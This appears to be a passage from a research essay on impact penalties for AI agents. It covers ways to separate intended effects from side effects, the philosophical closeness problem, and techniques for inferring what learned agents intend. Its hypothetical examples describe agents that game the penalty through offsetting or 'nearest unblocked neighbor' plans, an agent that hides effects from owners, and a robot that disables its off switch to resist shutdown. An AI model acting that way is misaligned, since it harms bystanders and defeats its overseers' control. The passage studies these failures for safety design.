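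A designer could use this technique against offsetting. If bystanders' lives are delicate, the agent calculates its penalty as if every bystander had survived. Killing them then doesn't lower the penalty, so the agent has no reason to do it. But the same calculation leaves out deaths that the agent causes by accident. If its drug factory poisoned a town, the deaths would not add to its penalty. Impact penalties are supposed to discourage this kind of accidental harm.

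The technique also needs more information about values than the mediation rule, which requires only the name of the goal variable. Farquhar and colleagues call deciding what is delicate "a complicated ethical decision". Both methods need a causal graph, and it is often unclear how to divide the real world into variables. Experiments can't generally measure path-specific effects that unfold over more than one time step, so designers have to rely on a simulator or further assumptions.

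### Subtracting the least impactful success

Krakovna's definition of a side effect as unnecessary impact suggests subtracting the impact that any success must have. Write d(a) for the distance between the result of plan a and the inaction baseline, and m for the smallest such distance among all plans that complete the task. For a successful plan,

impact(a) = d(a) − m

This removes the need to keep λ below 3.3 for the robot to make an omelette. Every omelette takes at least three eggs, so m is 3, and a robot that breaks three eggs scores 10 whatever the value of λ. If it also knocks over a vase, it scores 10 − λ. The designer can therefore raise λ as high as needed to protect the vase.

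Among successful plans, however, the subtraction changes nothing. If plans a and b both complete a task worth T points, the difference between their scores is

[T − λ(d(a) − m)] − [T − λ(d(b) − m)] = λ(d(b) − d(a))

The constant m cancels out, so the agent ranks the two plans as it would have under the plain penalty. In the cancer example, d is 100 for the honest cure and 0 for the cure with the killings. The cure with the killings is the least impactful success, so m is 0 and the honest cure still incurs a penalty of 100λ.

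If the designer excluded the killings by hand when calculating m, then m would be 100. The cure without the killings would incur no penalty, but the cure with the killings would have an impact of −100 and gain 100λ. Setting negative impacts to zero removes this bonus, so both plans have a penalty of zero. The agent is then no longer rewarded for killing a hundred people, but it still has no reason to spare them if killing them is at all convenient.

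In the other test cases, the rule gives the same rankings as the plain penalty. It ranks ordinary paint above replicating paint and a clean shutdown above one with a leak, but it still ranks an agent that keeps owners from noticing their cars above one that doesn't.

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which is about insuring what AI agents do, uses a related rule that starts from a default people fix in advance. It defines this "safe default" as the action that serves the same intent while committing the agent to as little as possible in the outside world. A contract lists which parts of that world count, such as ledgers, databases and messages to third parties. This leaves much less for an agent to offset, but only because people have written the list.

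### Measuring distance from a typical success

The typical-success rule builds on Arbital's idea of looking at what most ways of painting a car lead to. It compares a plan with the usual result of success instead of with inaction:

impact(a) = sum over all variables i of |Vᵢ(a) − tᵢ|

Vᵢ(a) is the value of variable i under plan a, and tᵢ is the variable's median value across a reference set of ways to complete the task.

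Suppose the reference set contains ten ways to paint one car. Nine use ordinary paint, applied with a brush, roller, spray gun and so on. The tenth uses replicating paint, which harms 50 bystanders. The owner notices the painted car in all ten cases. The median success therefore has one owner who notices and no harmed bystanders.

| Plan | Owners who notice | Bystanders harmed | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
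| Use a spray gun | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Use replicating paint | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Use a spray gun, then blur the owner's vision | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This rule does not penalize the owner's surprise, but it does penalize both the swarm and the offsetting. It also correctly penalizes the killings in the cancer case, because a typical cure leaves 900 deaths a year and the killings would raise the number to 1,000. The rule can also distinguish using up eggs from disabling an off switch, because every omelette uses up eggs but hardly any way of painting a car involves disabling a switch. An exemption for intended effects penalizes neither, and the mediation rule penalizes both.

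The median is important here because the mean number of harmed bystanders across the ten ways is 5. An agent measured against the mean would lose 5λ for using a spray gun and harming nobody, and it could avoid the loss by harming five people.

The rule also needs an exception for unfinished tasks. If someone switches the agent off before it starts, the car stays grey and the owner notices nothing, which differs from what typically happens when the task succeeds. The rule would penalize the agent for this difference, giving it a reason to resist being switched off. The designer can prevent this by returning to the inaction baseline whenever the task is unfinished.

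### An unusually safe shutdown

Arbital used the nuclear plant example to object to this approach. Suppose that most known ways of shutting down the plant release 5 units of radioactivity, and that one way, which uses extra filters, releases none. The median is 5, so an agent that fits the filters is penalized 5λ for departing from it, while an agent that releases the usual 5 units isn't penalized. People would want the agent to err on the side of preventing a release rather than produce a typical one.

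If the designer penalizes only values above the median, the filters incur no penalty, but neither does blurring the owner's vision, since it lowers the number of owners who notice. To get both cases right, the designer has to specify that lower radioactivity is good and that fewer owners noticing is bad.

Another option is to exempt every value between the one inaction would produce and the one a typical success would produce. The agent could then fit the filters without losing points, but it would still lose none for releasing 5 units. Suppose a cure also kills each patient on the day the cancer would have killed him. A typical cure would let the patient live longer, but this one returns his date of death to its inaction value, just as the filters do with the radioactivity. A rule based only on these values has to treat the lethal cure and the filters alike.

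The mediation rule can't separate them either, because the patient's survival and the release both result from achieving the goal. The cure was meant to keep the patient alive, but the power plant shutdown wasn't meant to cause the release. A principal could explain this difference in a sentence, but she would have to refer to what she wants.

### Choosing the reference set

The typical result depends on which plans the designer puts in the reference set. If the designer adds ten more recipes for replicating paint, each of which harms 50 people, then eleven of the twenty plans release a swarm. The median rises to 50, and an agent that uses ordinary paint loses 50λ. A capable AI might know thousands of such recipes and only a few ways to use ordinary paint.

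One part of Ashton's formula for oblique intention, the probability of a side effect given that the plan succeeds, comes close to defining goal-entailed effects. But it holds the plan fixed, so for replicating paint the probability of a swarm is 1. A definition of goal-entailed effects would have to let the plan vary:

P(effect | success by a plan drawn from the reference set) > C

With the original ten ways of achieving the goal and a threshold C of 0.95, noticing passes because its probability is 1, while the swarm fails because its probability is 0.1. This test defines goal-entailed effects precisely, but the definition depends on which plans are in the reference set and how likely the designer makes each one.

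The designer could look for a principled way to fill the set. Lindner and colleagues informally call an action typical if agents commonly use it for a wide variety of tasks. Moving around is typical in this sense, and firing a weapon is atypical. A set built from typical actions would contain brushes and leave out self-copying machines, but it might also leave out every real cure for cancer.

Alternatively, the designer could ask how people would do the job. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes a related reference value from a blog post by Kosoy, which is the performance expected of an agent that always hands the decision to a human. Human practice is a good standard for painting cars, which people have done millions of times. It offers little guidance on tasks that people have never managed, which are the ones for which they would most want a powerful AI. Human practice can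 also be careless. If people usually cause a small leak when they shut down a plant, the standard would allow the AI to cause one too.

### How each criterion treats the test cases

The table applies each criterion to the four standard cases and to the killings that keep the death rate steady. Where a criterion relies on a distance measure, the last column assumes that the measure counts total deaths.

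| Criterion | Cured patients, larger population | Owners notice pink cars | Swarm from replicating paint | Radioactive release | Does killing others lower the penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Desired result* | *Exempt* | *Exempt* | *Counted* | *Counted* | *No* |
| Plain penalty, inaction baseline | Counted | Counted | Counted | Counted | Yes |
| Count foreseeable, proximate effects | Counted | Counted | Counted | Counted | Yes |
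| Exempt intended goals and means | Survival exempt, population counted | Counted | Counted once the cars are pink | Counted | Yes |
| Exempt virtually certain effects | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt if certain | Exempt if certain | No, but the killings are exempt |
| Exempt what the principal approved | Exempt if approved | Exempt if approved | Counted unless approved | Counted unless approved | Yes, unless she approved a lower death rate |
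| Count effects that block people's goals | Exempt, except perhaps for hospital income | Exempt | Counted | Counted | No |
| Mediation | Exempt | Exempt | Counted | Exempt if the shutdown itself causes it | No |
| Least impactful success | Counted | Counted | Counted | Counted | Yes |
| Typical success | Exempt | Exempt | Counted | Exempt up to the usual amount | No |

Mediation and typical success each get only one case wrong, and it is the same case. The criterion based on people's goals does at least as well, but someone has to list and weight those goals. These scores are not strong evidence, because there are only a handful of cases and designers have known them for years, so they can adjust a goal variable or a reference set until the criterion gives the right answer.

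A rule that handled new cases without a fresh value judgment for each would settle the matter. To test such a rule, its designer would have to fix the formula, the method for naming goal variables and the method for building reference sets, and then let other people write the tasks and judge the effects. The tasks should include pairs like the lethal cure and the filtered shutdown, which have the same causal structure but call for opposite answers, so a rule that uses only causal structure will get one of each pair wrong. It is not yet known how much information about values the rule would also need. A few general statements, such as that early death and radioactivity are harmful, might be enough to sort hundreds of unfamiliar pairs. But if each new pair needed its own ruling, the designer would have to write the list that the penalty was meant to replace.

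## How the description of an effect changes its classification

Any rule that treats intended effects differently from side effects has to divide an act's results into separate effects, and there is usually more than one way to do this. Suppose an agent frees space on a shared disk by deleting a colleague's photographs. The loss of the photographs could be part of freeing the space, a means to it, or a side effect, depending on how finely someone describes what happened.

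Philosophers call this the closeness problem because it arises when a harm is very close to what someone was trying to do. It threatens the doctrine of double effect, under which intended harm is harder to justify than merely foreseen harm. *The Closeness Problem* (Stuchlik, 2021) describes the worry that people can have such specific intentions that they hardly ever need to intend a harm.

### Three cases

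Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined a party of cave explorers whose leader, a fat man, gets stuck in the mouth of the cave while floodwater rises behind him. The others can escape by blasting him out of the way with a stick of dynamite. Foot found it ridiculous for them to say that they merely foresaw his death because they wanted "only to blow him into small pieces". Yet their plan doesn't require his death, since they could leave just as easily if he somehow survived the explosion. A strict definition of a means can therefore leave out a death that no ordinary person would separate from the blast.

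Her other case came from Catholic teaching. A woman in labour will die unless a surgeon crushes the child's skull. Defenders of the doctrine forbade this operation as intentional killing, but they allowed a surgeon to remove a pregnant woman's cancerous womb, which also kills the fetus. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that the child's death isn't strictly a means to saving the mother. Foot replied that the crushing and the death are one event under two descriptions or, if they are two events, are much too close to separate. She admitted that defenders would have trouble saying how close is too close. Any answer has to count the death as part of crushing the skull but not as part of removing the womb. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is hard because one could plausibly call the death a side effect in both operations, or a means in both.

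Jonathan Bennett applied the problem to terror bombing, the doctrine's standard example of intended harm. *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) recounts his case, in which the bomber needs the civilians only to *seem* dead until the war ends. The plan would have worked just as well if they came back to life afterwards. If even this bomber does not intend to kill, the doctrine rules out hardly anything.

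The obvious reply is that the bomber makes the civilians seem dead by killing them, so their deaths are a means. FitzPatrick (2006) gives this reply in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, but shows that the bomber can avoid it by saying he meant only to hit people hard enough to leave them looking dead, and that their deaths were a further result.

The reply may also classify too many deaths as intended. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) points out that if the bomber kills in order to make people seem dead, then someone whose only way of stopping an attacker is lethal may also be killing in order to stop him. Many defenders of the doctrine, following Aquinas, want to call the attacker's death unintended.

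### Effects that constitute one another

FitzPatrick proposed that two effects are too close to separate when one constitutes the other instead of merely causing it. If a driver turns a runaway trolley away from a crowd and onto a side track, the turn causes the death of a person standing there. But when explorers blow a man to bits with dynamite, his being blown to bits constitutes his being killed, so they cannot aim at one without the other if they know how the two are related.

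FitzPatrick preferred this to three simpler tests that Bennett had already found wanting.

| Two effects are too close if... | Problem |
|---|---|
| The agent brings about both by the same act | Turning the trolley is the same act as killing the person on the side track |
| The first makes the second inevitable | The driver may be certain that the trolley will kill that person |
| The first logically entails the second | A crushed skull does not logically entail death |

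FitzPatrick's own test needs an exception for conventions. A teacher who fails a student may know that under university rules an F makes the student ineligible for financial aid. The grade constitutes the ineligibility, but the teacher may intend only to give the grade the work deserves. FitzPatrick therefore limits his account to relations that hold by nature rather than through rules other people made.

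This limit is hard to apply to software. FitzPatrick gives the example that erasing a computer file constitutes erasing the text in it. But the effect of deleting a file depends on the system's design, and many systems keep deleted files in a recycle bin. It is unclear whether the connection between deleting a file and losing its text is natural or conventional.

FitzPatrick's treatment of containers is also puzzling. He holds that destroying an area constitutes destroying the people in it, so a bomber who flattens a district to kill one militant cannot say that he merely foresaw the civilian deaths. He argues that removing a womb does not constitute killing the fetus inside, because the two events happen to different objects, but a district and its residents are different objects too. He could reply that destroying something destroys its contents, while removing it does not. In that case,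 a surgeon who destroyed the womb with radiation would intend the fetus's death, while a surgeon who cut the womb out would merely foresee it.

FitzPatrick accepts that there will be grey areas and gives no necessary and sufficient conditions, because he thinks the subject is too messy for them. *The Doctrine of Double Effect*, a short essay that argues for rejecting the doctrine, reports the objection by the philosophers Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless that a theory needs a definition to support its classification of new cases. A person might use judgment instead, but a program that scores unfamiliar plans needs some rule.

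### Involving the victim

In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) avoided the question of closeness by using his notion of direct agency, the deliberate involvement of victims to further a purpose. Bennett's bomber fits this description even if he doesn't intend anyone's death, because he needs his bombs to hit people.

David Lewis suggested a harder case, in which enemy leaders will give up once they see bombs explode over a distant city, an instant before the blast kills anyone. Quinn replied that this bomber still means to involve the residents, by exploding bombs above them. Fischer and colleagues then changed the case so that an optical illusion convinces the leaders to give up. The plane produces the illusion on its final approach and then drops its bombs automatically. This bomber doesn't use the residents at all, so Quinn should find the second raid easier to justify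 than the first, although the two seem equally bad.

FitzPatrick describes a bomber who plans to destroy an empty city that the enemy government believes is full. The residents return at the last minute, and he bombs the city anyway. Their presence contributes nothing to his plan, so Quinn's account again groups him with pilots who merely foresee civilian deaths.

Quinn's account can also make a plan look worse than it should. In another example from Fischer and colleagues, Jack wants to talk to Mary alone in the library, so he persuades Sam to drive to a coffeehouse. Jack knows that drunk drivers are racing nearby and foresees that one of them will kill Sam. Jack's plan involves Sam and leads to his death, so Quinn has to group Jack with the terror bomber, although Sam's death is of no use to Jack. Quinn could require the harm to come from the exact feature of the plan that was useful. But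 Jack needed only Sam's absence from the library and the terror bomber needed people only to seem dead, both of which are harmless in themselves. To separate the two cases, Quinn would have to say that seeming dead is closer to death than leaving the library is, and he wanted to avoid relying on such judgments of closeness.

In *Three Cheers for Double Effect*, Nelkin and Rickless (2014) keep Quinn's distinction but apply it only to cases in which someone must suffer harm for a good to come about, no smaller harm would suffice, and the agent foresees the harm. In such cases, if all else is equal, involving the victim needs a stronger justification. These conditions rule out the comparison with Jack, who could have sent Sam somewhere safe.

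Proponents of the revised doctrine argue that it withstands the counterexamples, but its limit does not by itself determine what counts as involving someone. The limit also makes the doctrine less useful for an impact penalty. If the agent could have moved the photographs to another disk, their loss was unnecessary, so the revised doctrine does not apply. If the loss was necessary, the agent has to know which harm is least serious, and that depends on people's values.

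### The loop

Another trolley case tests whether someone must intend everything their plan relies on. The side track now loops back to the main line, where the five people are. The diverted trolley would still reach them, except that it first hits a man on the loop and his body stops it. The person at the switch seems to use the man as a means of saving the five.

Frances Kamm disagrees, distinguishing between doing something *in order to* produce an effect and doing it *because* the effect will occur. A host may throw a party to have fun, but go ahead only because the guests will feel indebted and help clean up. The host relies on their feeling indebted but does not throw the party to make them feel that way. In the loop case, turning the trolley removes the threat that the five already face but creates a new one from the other direction. The person turns the trolley because the man will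 block it, but need not intend to hit him. Kamm calls this the doctrine of triple effect because it adds a third kind of effect to those that people intend and those they merely foresee.

The difference could show in what the person does if the man begins to climb off the track. Someone who aimed at hitting him would push him back, but someone who had only relied on the hit might not. An agent that maximizes reward will push him back whenever the reward for saving the five lives outweighs the effort and any penalty. Kamm's distinction therefore depends on restraint that a designer would have to build into the agent separately.

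*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) models how people infer intentions in trolley cases. The model uses a causal graph that includes the agent's decisions and the value of each result. It identifies what the agent intends by finding the smallest sets of variables whose removal would change the agent's best plan. On an ordinary side track, removing the person there changes nothing, because the agent would still turn the trolley to save the five. If the side track loops back to the main track, removing the man would change the plan, because the agent needs the trolley to hit him.

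The graph has separate variables for hitting the man and killing him, and removing the killing doesn't change the agent's plan. The program therefore classifies hitting the man as intended, but not killing him. If the researchers had used a single variable for "hit and killed", the program would have classified the killing as intended too.

To test the model, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues showed 100 people 11 versions of the ordinary side-track case. In every version, a man at a switch turned the trolley onto the side track. Each track held one, two or five strangers, or the man's brother. Participants said whether turning the trolley was permissible, whether he did it in order to kill those on the side track, and whether he did it in order to save those on the main track. They also rated whether he valued all lives equally or only those of loved ones. The model treats each intention as a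 guess about what the man wants, given what he did. It predicts permissibility by giving a weight of 0.8 to intention and 0.2 to the number of lives saved or lost.

The model's predictions correlated at 0.97 with the participants' average answers, and a version with three main parameters instead of five reached 0.95. In every version of the trolley scenario, people were more likely to think that the man acted to save than to kill. They were most likely to think that he meant to kill when turning the trolley saved no more people than it killed, or when it killed his brother.

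This is good evidence about how people infer desires from choices, but it does not address the closeness problem. Every version used the same fork in the track, and the researchers never asked people to separate hitting from killing. For the loop, they compared their model only with an earlier finding that people judge turning the trolley less permissible there than on an ordinary side track.

The results offer another explanation for an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If someone turned a trolley onto a workman to spare a rare wildflower, people might say that he intended the death, although they would not say this if he had done it to spare five people. The encyclopedia suggests that moral disapproval may affect how people describe the death. But choosing to kill a man for a flower is also evidence that he wanted the man dead, and the model would infer that desire without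 any moral judgment.

### Two models of a full disk

A designer who writes a causal model must also choose how to divide up effects. In the disk example, suppose the agent earns 10 points for freeing enough space. Deleting the photographs subtracts 1 point for effort, and moving them to another disk subtracts 4. The penalty exempts whatever the agent intends, and losing the photographs counts as one unit of impact.

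The guarantee test described earlier counts an effect as intended if, once that effect is guaranteed, the agent could do at least as well by doing nothing. The first model has this chain of variables:

delete command → photographs deleted → space free → reward

If a programmer guarantees that the photographs are deleted, the space is free without any action and the agent scores 10. This is more than the 9 it gets by deleting them itself, so the agent intends the deletion as a means.

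The second model describes the disk in more detail. Deleting a file usually does two things. It releases the blocks of storage that the file occupied, and it stops people from opening the file. The command therefore has two branches:

delete command → blocks released → space free → reward

delete command → colleague cannot open the photographs

If a programmer guarantees only that the colleague cannot open the photographs, the blocks remain full and the agent scores 0 by doing nothing, so the loss is now a side effect.

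| | Chain model | Branching model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the photographs | Means, exempt | Side effect, counted |
| Score for deleting | 9 | 9 − λ |
| Score for moving | 6 | 6 |
| What the agent does if λ = 5 | Deletes them | Moves them |

Both models correctly predict what happens if the agent deletes the photographs, moves them or does nothing, so we cannot choose between the models by their accuracy about those options. A third model might record only how much of the disk is full. Losing the photographs would then be part of freeing the space, and there would be no separate effect to classify under the penalty.

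Bennett's bomber can be modeled in the same two ways. The deaths are a means in the coarser model, where an arrow runs from the civilians' deaths to their seeming dead, but a side effect in the finer one, where separate arrows run from the bombs to the motionless bodies and to the deaths. The bomber prefers the finer model because the doctrine treats intended harm more severely. An agent whose penalty exempts intended effects benefits from the coarser one. FitzPatrick's account would also help this agent, because anything that constitutes an intended effect would also be exempt.

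Other criteria also depend on descriptions. The mediation rule exempts effects that run only through the goal variable. If the designer names that variable "free space", the loss of the photographs counts as a side effect, but if she names it "old files removed", the rule exempts the colleague's loss as a consequence of success. A principal who permits the agent to "clear the disk" may not realize that this permits deleting the photographs.

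### Plans that fit the variables

A person looking for an excuse usually redescribes something they have already done. An agent with a fixed set of variables cannot redescribe its actions, but it can look for plans that score well under those variables.

Suppose the designer chooses the branching model and sets λ at 5, so deleting the photographs scores 4 and moving them scores 6. The agent then finds a third plan, replacing every photograph with a tiny thumbnail, which frees enough space and loses 2 points for effort. The colleague can still open every file, so the variable that was supposed to protect the photographs does not change and the agent incurs no penalty. The plan scores 8, even though it ruins the photographs.

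Arbital calls this kind of plan the "nearest unblocked neighbor". The penalty rules out the best plan, so the agent moves to a similar one that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. This becomes more likely as the agent compares more plans. If one successful plan in a thousand causes a harm that the variables don't measure, an agent picking at random among the thousand would choose it 0.1% of the time, but an agent that compares them all will choose it every time if it has the highest score.

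The problem gets worse if the agent also learns the causal model that classifies its effects. Training that rewards low penalties could then favour models in which harmful effects look like part of the goal. Ashton raises a related possibility, that an algorithm might misjudge the likelihood of a result to avoid being classed as intending it. A designer can prevent this by keeping the classifying model fixed and separate from the agent's training, but a fixed model, like a whitelist, can miss new kinds of effect.

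### Choosing variables before the verdict

*Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* argues that the strongest version of the closeness problem may be a dilemma that nobody has solved. Designers could avoid it if they could choose variables independently of which effects they wanted to exempt.

One could treat two effects as separate whenever it is possible to produce one without the other, but the result depends on what "possible" means. If it means possible with the tools at hand, the test joins too many effects. The trolley driver cannot save the crowd without killing the person on the side track, so the rescue and the death count as one effect. If it means possible in principle, the test separates too many. A film crew could make people seem dead without hurting them, so Bennett's bomber can again call the deaths a side effect.

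*What Have I Done?* (Chappell, 2013) rejects attempts to define closeness and relies instead on people's shared understanding of what counts as doing a given action. Most people would probably say that anyone who deletes a folder of photographs destroys the photographs, whatever they needed the space for, and they might say the same about the thumbnails. A designer could collect such judgments in advance, but Knobe's chairman experiments suggest that people's descriptions may already reflect their moral verdicts.

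An experiment could check this by having two groups separately list the variables for a set of unfamiliar tasks, without knowing how the penalty works or which outcomes other people consider harmful. A third group would judge which effects should be penalized. If both lists led to the same classifications, and these matched the third group's judgments, designers would have a usable method that did not require deciding in advance which effects to penalize. If the lists often led to different classifications, as the two disk models do, the classification would depend on who wrote the list.

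A designer could use several models at once and exempt an effect only if the agent intends it under all of them. The agent would then lose points for deleting the photographs, because their loss is a side effect in the branching model. But if the models are detailed, the agent would also lose points for effects that the principal accepts. For example, one model might separate the beaten egg, which an omelette requires, from the loss of a whole egg that someone could have sold. The kitchen robot would then lose points for every egg it broke.

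## Finding out what a learned agent intends and foresees

Even if designers agreed on how to divide the world into variables, a penalty based on intention or foresight would still depend on what the agent wants and expects. Bob's arson was easy to classify because the example supplied his payoffs. Some older AI programs were nearly as easy to classify because their programmers wrote the intentions into the code, as Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues point out in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023).

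Training adjusts a huge set of numbers in a learned agent until the agent scores well, and none of those numbers is labelled "goal" or "belief". To find out what the agent intends and foresees, researchers have to look for evidence in what it does, in the activity inside its network, or in the reasoning it writes down before it acts.

### Fixing an outcome and watching the agent

Ward and colleagues' main definition of intention compares expected utilities, so applying it requires knowing the agent's goals. They also proposed a test that uses only behaviour. Researchers watch what the agent does, fix one or more outcomes at the values they had, and watch again. If the agent changes its policy, those outcomes count as intended, provided that fixing only some of them would not have produced the change.

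Researchers could test what Bob intends without knowing how much he values the insurance money. They could first either send him the money or destroy Alice's car, then see whether he still lights the fire.

Ward and colleagues proved that this test agrees with their main definition under two assumptions. The agent must be robustly optimal, meaning it follows the best policy for its goals under every possible intervention. It must also prefer its policy to the alternative only when the policy is strictly better. Suppose Bob's garage is worthless and lighting it costs him nothing, so that once he has the money, he neither gains nor loses by lighting the fire. If he lit it anyway, the test would fail to detect his intention.

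One half of the proof starts from the fact that fixing an outcome at the value it has under the agent's policy does not change that policy's reward. If the agent did not intend the outcome, the policy therefore still beats the alternative after the fix, and an optimal agent would keep the policy. So an optimal agent that switches to the alternative must have intended the outcome.

Robust optimality is a demanding assumption. Suppose a painting robot learned to tape over its switch at the start of each shift because people kept switching it off during training. A researcher then disconnects the switch, so the robot is sure to stay on. A robustly optimal robot would stop using the tape, but one acting from habit would continue. The test would classify staying on as unintended for the habitual robot, even though training produced the habit because it kept the robot on. The test can also err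 in the other direction. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that it may ascribe intentions to any system that adapts when its environment changes, even one that hardly resembles a rational agent.

### CoinRun and GPT-4

Ward and colleagues first applied the test to experiments that other researchers had run on CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The trained agent ran to the end and ignored coins that the researchers placed elsewhere. It kept running to the end even when they put a coin directly in front of it, which more or less guaranteed it would get the coin. By the behavioural test, it had not intended to get the coin. A second agent, trained on levels with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when a coin was in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin. Ward and colleagues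 did not check every combination of outcomes, which would have been infeasible.

The result matters for any penalty that exempts an agent's goal. The designer rewarded both agents for getting the coin, but one learned to pursue something else. A penalty that exempts whatever the agent intends would exempt that other goal, which nobody set. The designer could exempt getting the coin instead, but the exemption would then depend on what the principal wants, and the penalty would no longer use the test of what the agent intends.

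Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model that far more capable ones have since replaced. In one dialogue, a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 urged the user to call for emergency help instead. When the researchers added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin for anyone not allergic to it. By the test, this change means that GPT-4 had intended the user to get help.

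In another dialogue, the researchers told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit and stopped once the user said the word, but kept hinting if the user said "apple". When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it steered the conversation towards monkeys first, so the test detected a means as well as a goal.

The test did less well with a translation. GPT-4 translated a French text into English when a user asked, but refused when the user also named the text's subject and claimed to know about it already. Holding the user's knowledge fixed had changed GPT-4's behaviour, so a naive reading of the test implies that it had translated the text to teach the user what it contained.

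Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised the subject until the user named it, in which case the test attributes an intention that GPT-4 did not have. Or it may have recognised the subject from the start, and the user's remark changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. If so, the intention may have been real.

The researchers could have narrowed this down with a control, a remark that named the subject but in which the user claimed to know nothing about it. If GPT-4 had refused that request too, the name rather than the guarantee would explain the refusal. This difficulty arises whenever researchers fix an outcome by describing it in a prompt, because the description also gives the model new information. With an agent that uses tools, they can change the environment instead. For example, to find out why an agent deletes a colleague's photographs,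 they could free the disk space some other way and see whether it still deletes them.

### The intention quotient

Cano Córdoba and colleagues ask how close an agent comes to the most effective way of causing an outcome. They use a model of the environment to calculate three probabilities: the chance of the outcome under the agent's own policy, and the highest and lowest chances under any available policy. The intention quotient is

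(P(agent) − P(lowest)) / (P(highest) − P(lowest))

The quotient is 1 if the agent does all it can to bring about the outcome, and 0 if it does all it can to prevent it. When the denominator, called the scope of agency, is small, the agent could hardly have affected the outcome, so the quotient is weak evidence.

They illustrated this with a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on a slippery road where a parked truck blocks the view. The car's quotient was 0.73 but its scope of agency was only 0.18, so the crash alone was not enough to determine whether it was deliberate. The researchers then varied the slipperiness, the view and the pedestrian's caution, and calculated what the car's policy would do in each variation. If the average scope was at least 0.5, they counted an average quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against it. *Towards Responsible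 AI*, Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, explains how he and his colleagues designed the three drivers they compared.

| Driver | Scenarios analysed | Quotient | Scope of agency | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the pedestrian when it gets the chance | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intention |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Undecided |
| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intention |

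The verdicts matched how the drivers were designed, and the reckless driver ranked between the other two, roughly as it would under criminal law. But the test covered only three hand-built drivers in one scene, and nobody checked whether people would judge them the same way.

The thesis also defines an agent as committed to an outcome if, from some point on, its quotient stays high as long as the outcome is neither nearly impossible nor nearly certain. This resembles Bratman's observation that people who intend something try again when it fails to happen.

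The quotient has a serious weakness for an impact penalty, because it gives a side effect that is certain to happen the same score as a goal. When Bob burns his garage, Alice's car is sure to burn too. He could have avoided its loss entirely but made it certain, so his quotient for the loss is 1, the same as for the payout. Varying the scene helps distinguish the two. If Alice had parked down the street, someone who wanted to destroy her car would have gone after it, but Bob would still have burned only the garage, and his quotient for the car would be 0. The quotient averaged over scenes, however, depends on how many of each kind the investigator includes.

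The quotient also doesn't account for what the agent believes. The thesis describes a car that misreads speed limits of 30 as 80 and accelerates accordingly. It scores as an intentional speeder, even though it is trying to obey the limit. Cano Córdoba defends this result because other road users face the same danger either way. That danger is a good reason to count the speeding against the car, but not to exempt it from an impact penalty as intended.

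The calculation also requires an accurate model of everything that affects the outcome. The simulated street had about 120,000 states. A model of an office, with its email, shared files and staff, would be far larger and much harder to get right.

### Beliefs and actions in a grid

To penalize an agent for the effects it foresees, we need to know what it expects as well as what it aims to do. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the expectations of gpt-oss-20b, a small language model. The model had to fetch a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid. At each step, it received the whole grid as text, wrote out its reasoning and chose one of four directions.

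The researchers estimated the model's beliefs in two ways. They trained probes, small classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input, to predict where the agent was, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. They also asked the model questions, such as whether there was a wall to its left. To estimate how much the model seemed to value each state, they found the values that best explained its moves.

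The probes and the values together give the belief-action gap, which is the expected value of the best move under the decoded belief minus the expected value of the move the model made. Suppose the decoded belief is that the agent is just left of the key with probability 0.8 and just below it with probability 0.2, and that reaching the key is worth 1. Moving right then has an expected value of 0.8 and moving up has an expected value of 0.2, so if the model moves up, the gap is 0.6.

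Over 200 trajectories with 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced the model to move before any reasoning, and 0.268 when it reasoned first. The improvement did not come from a more accurate representation of the grid, because on states the probes had not been trained on, they identified the agent's exact cell 34.8% of the time before the reasoning and only 13.1% afterwards.

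These figures depend on how accurate the estimated values are. The values predicted 29.2% of unseen moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. The earlier gap in particular may partly reflect a poor estimate of the model's goal. Also, a successful probe shows that information is present in the network, but not that the model uses it.

The model's answers to direct questions support the same conclusion without relying on those values. In three cases that Okcu and colleagues examined, the model had chosen a direction even though it correctly answered that a wall blocked it. They also tracked 682 moments when the model's preferred move changed mid-reasoning. At least one of its answers about the current state changed between right and wrong in only 14 of them. An observer who inferred beliefs from moves would often have wrongly concluded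 that the model had misread the grid. Similarly, an agent might register that a colleague still needs a folder and delete it anyway, which would look like ignorance to an observer who saw only the deletion.

### When the choice is made

An agent's preference can settle well before the choice appears in its written reasoning, which seems to be the most direct evidence of what it intends. Okcu and colleagues took 1,276 decisions from 95 trajectories, cut the reasoning off at many points and made the model choose immediately. In the median decision, the preferred move stopped changing 49% of the way through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, the reasoning included an explicit statement of the choice. The preference had settled before that statement in all but about one in a thousand of these, typically 523 tokens (words or pieces of words) earlier.

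The reasoning still affected the choice. When the researchers inserted a sentence asserting that the model's second-favourite move was correct, the model switched to that move in every case where its confidence had been below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where it had been at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases. Directly editing the network's activity mostly failed to produce the intended move, although a probe at the same place in the network could read how decided the model was.

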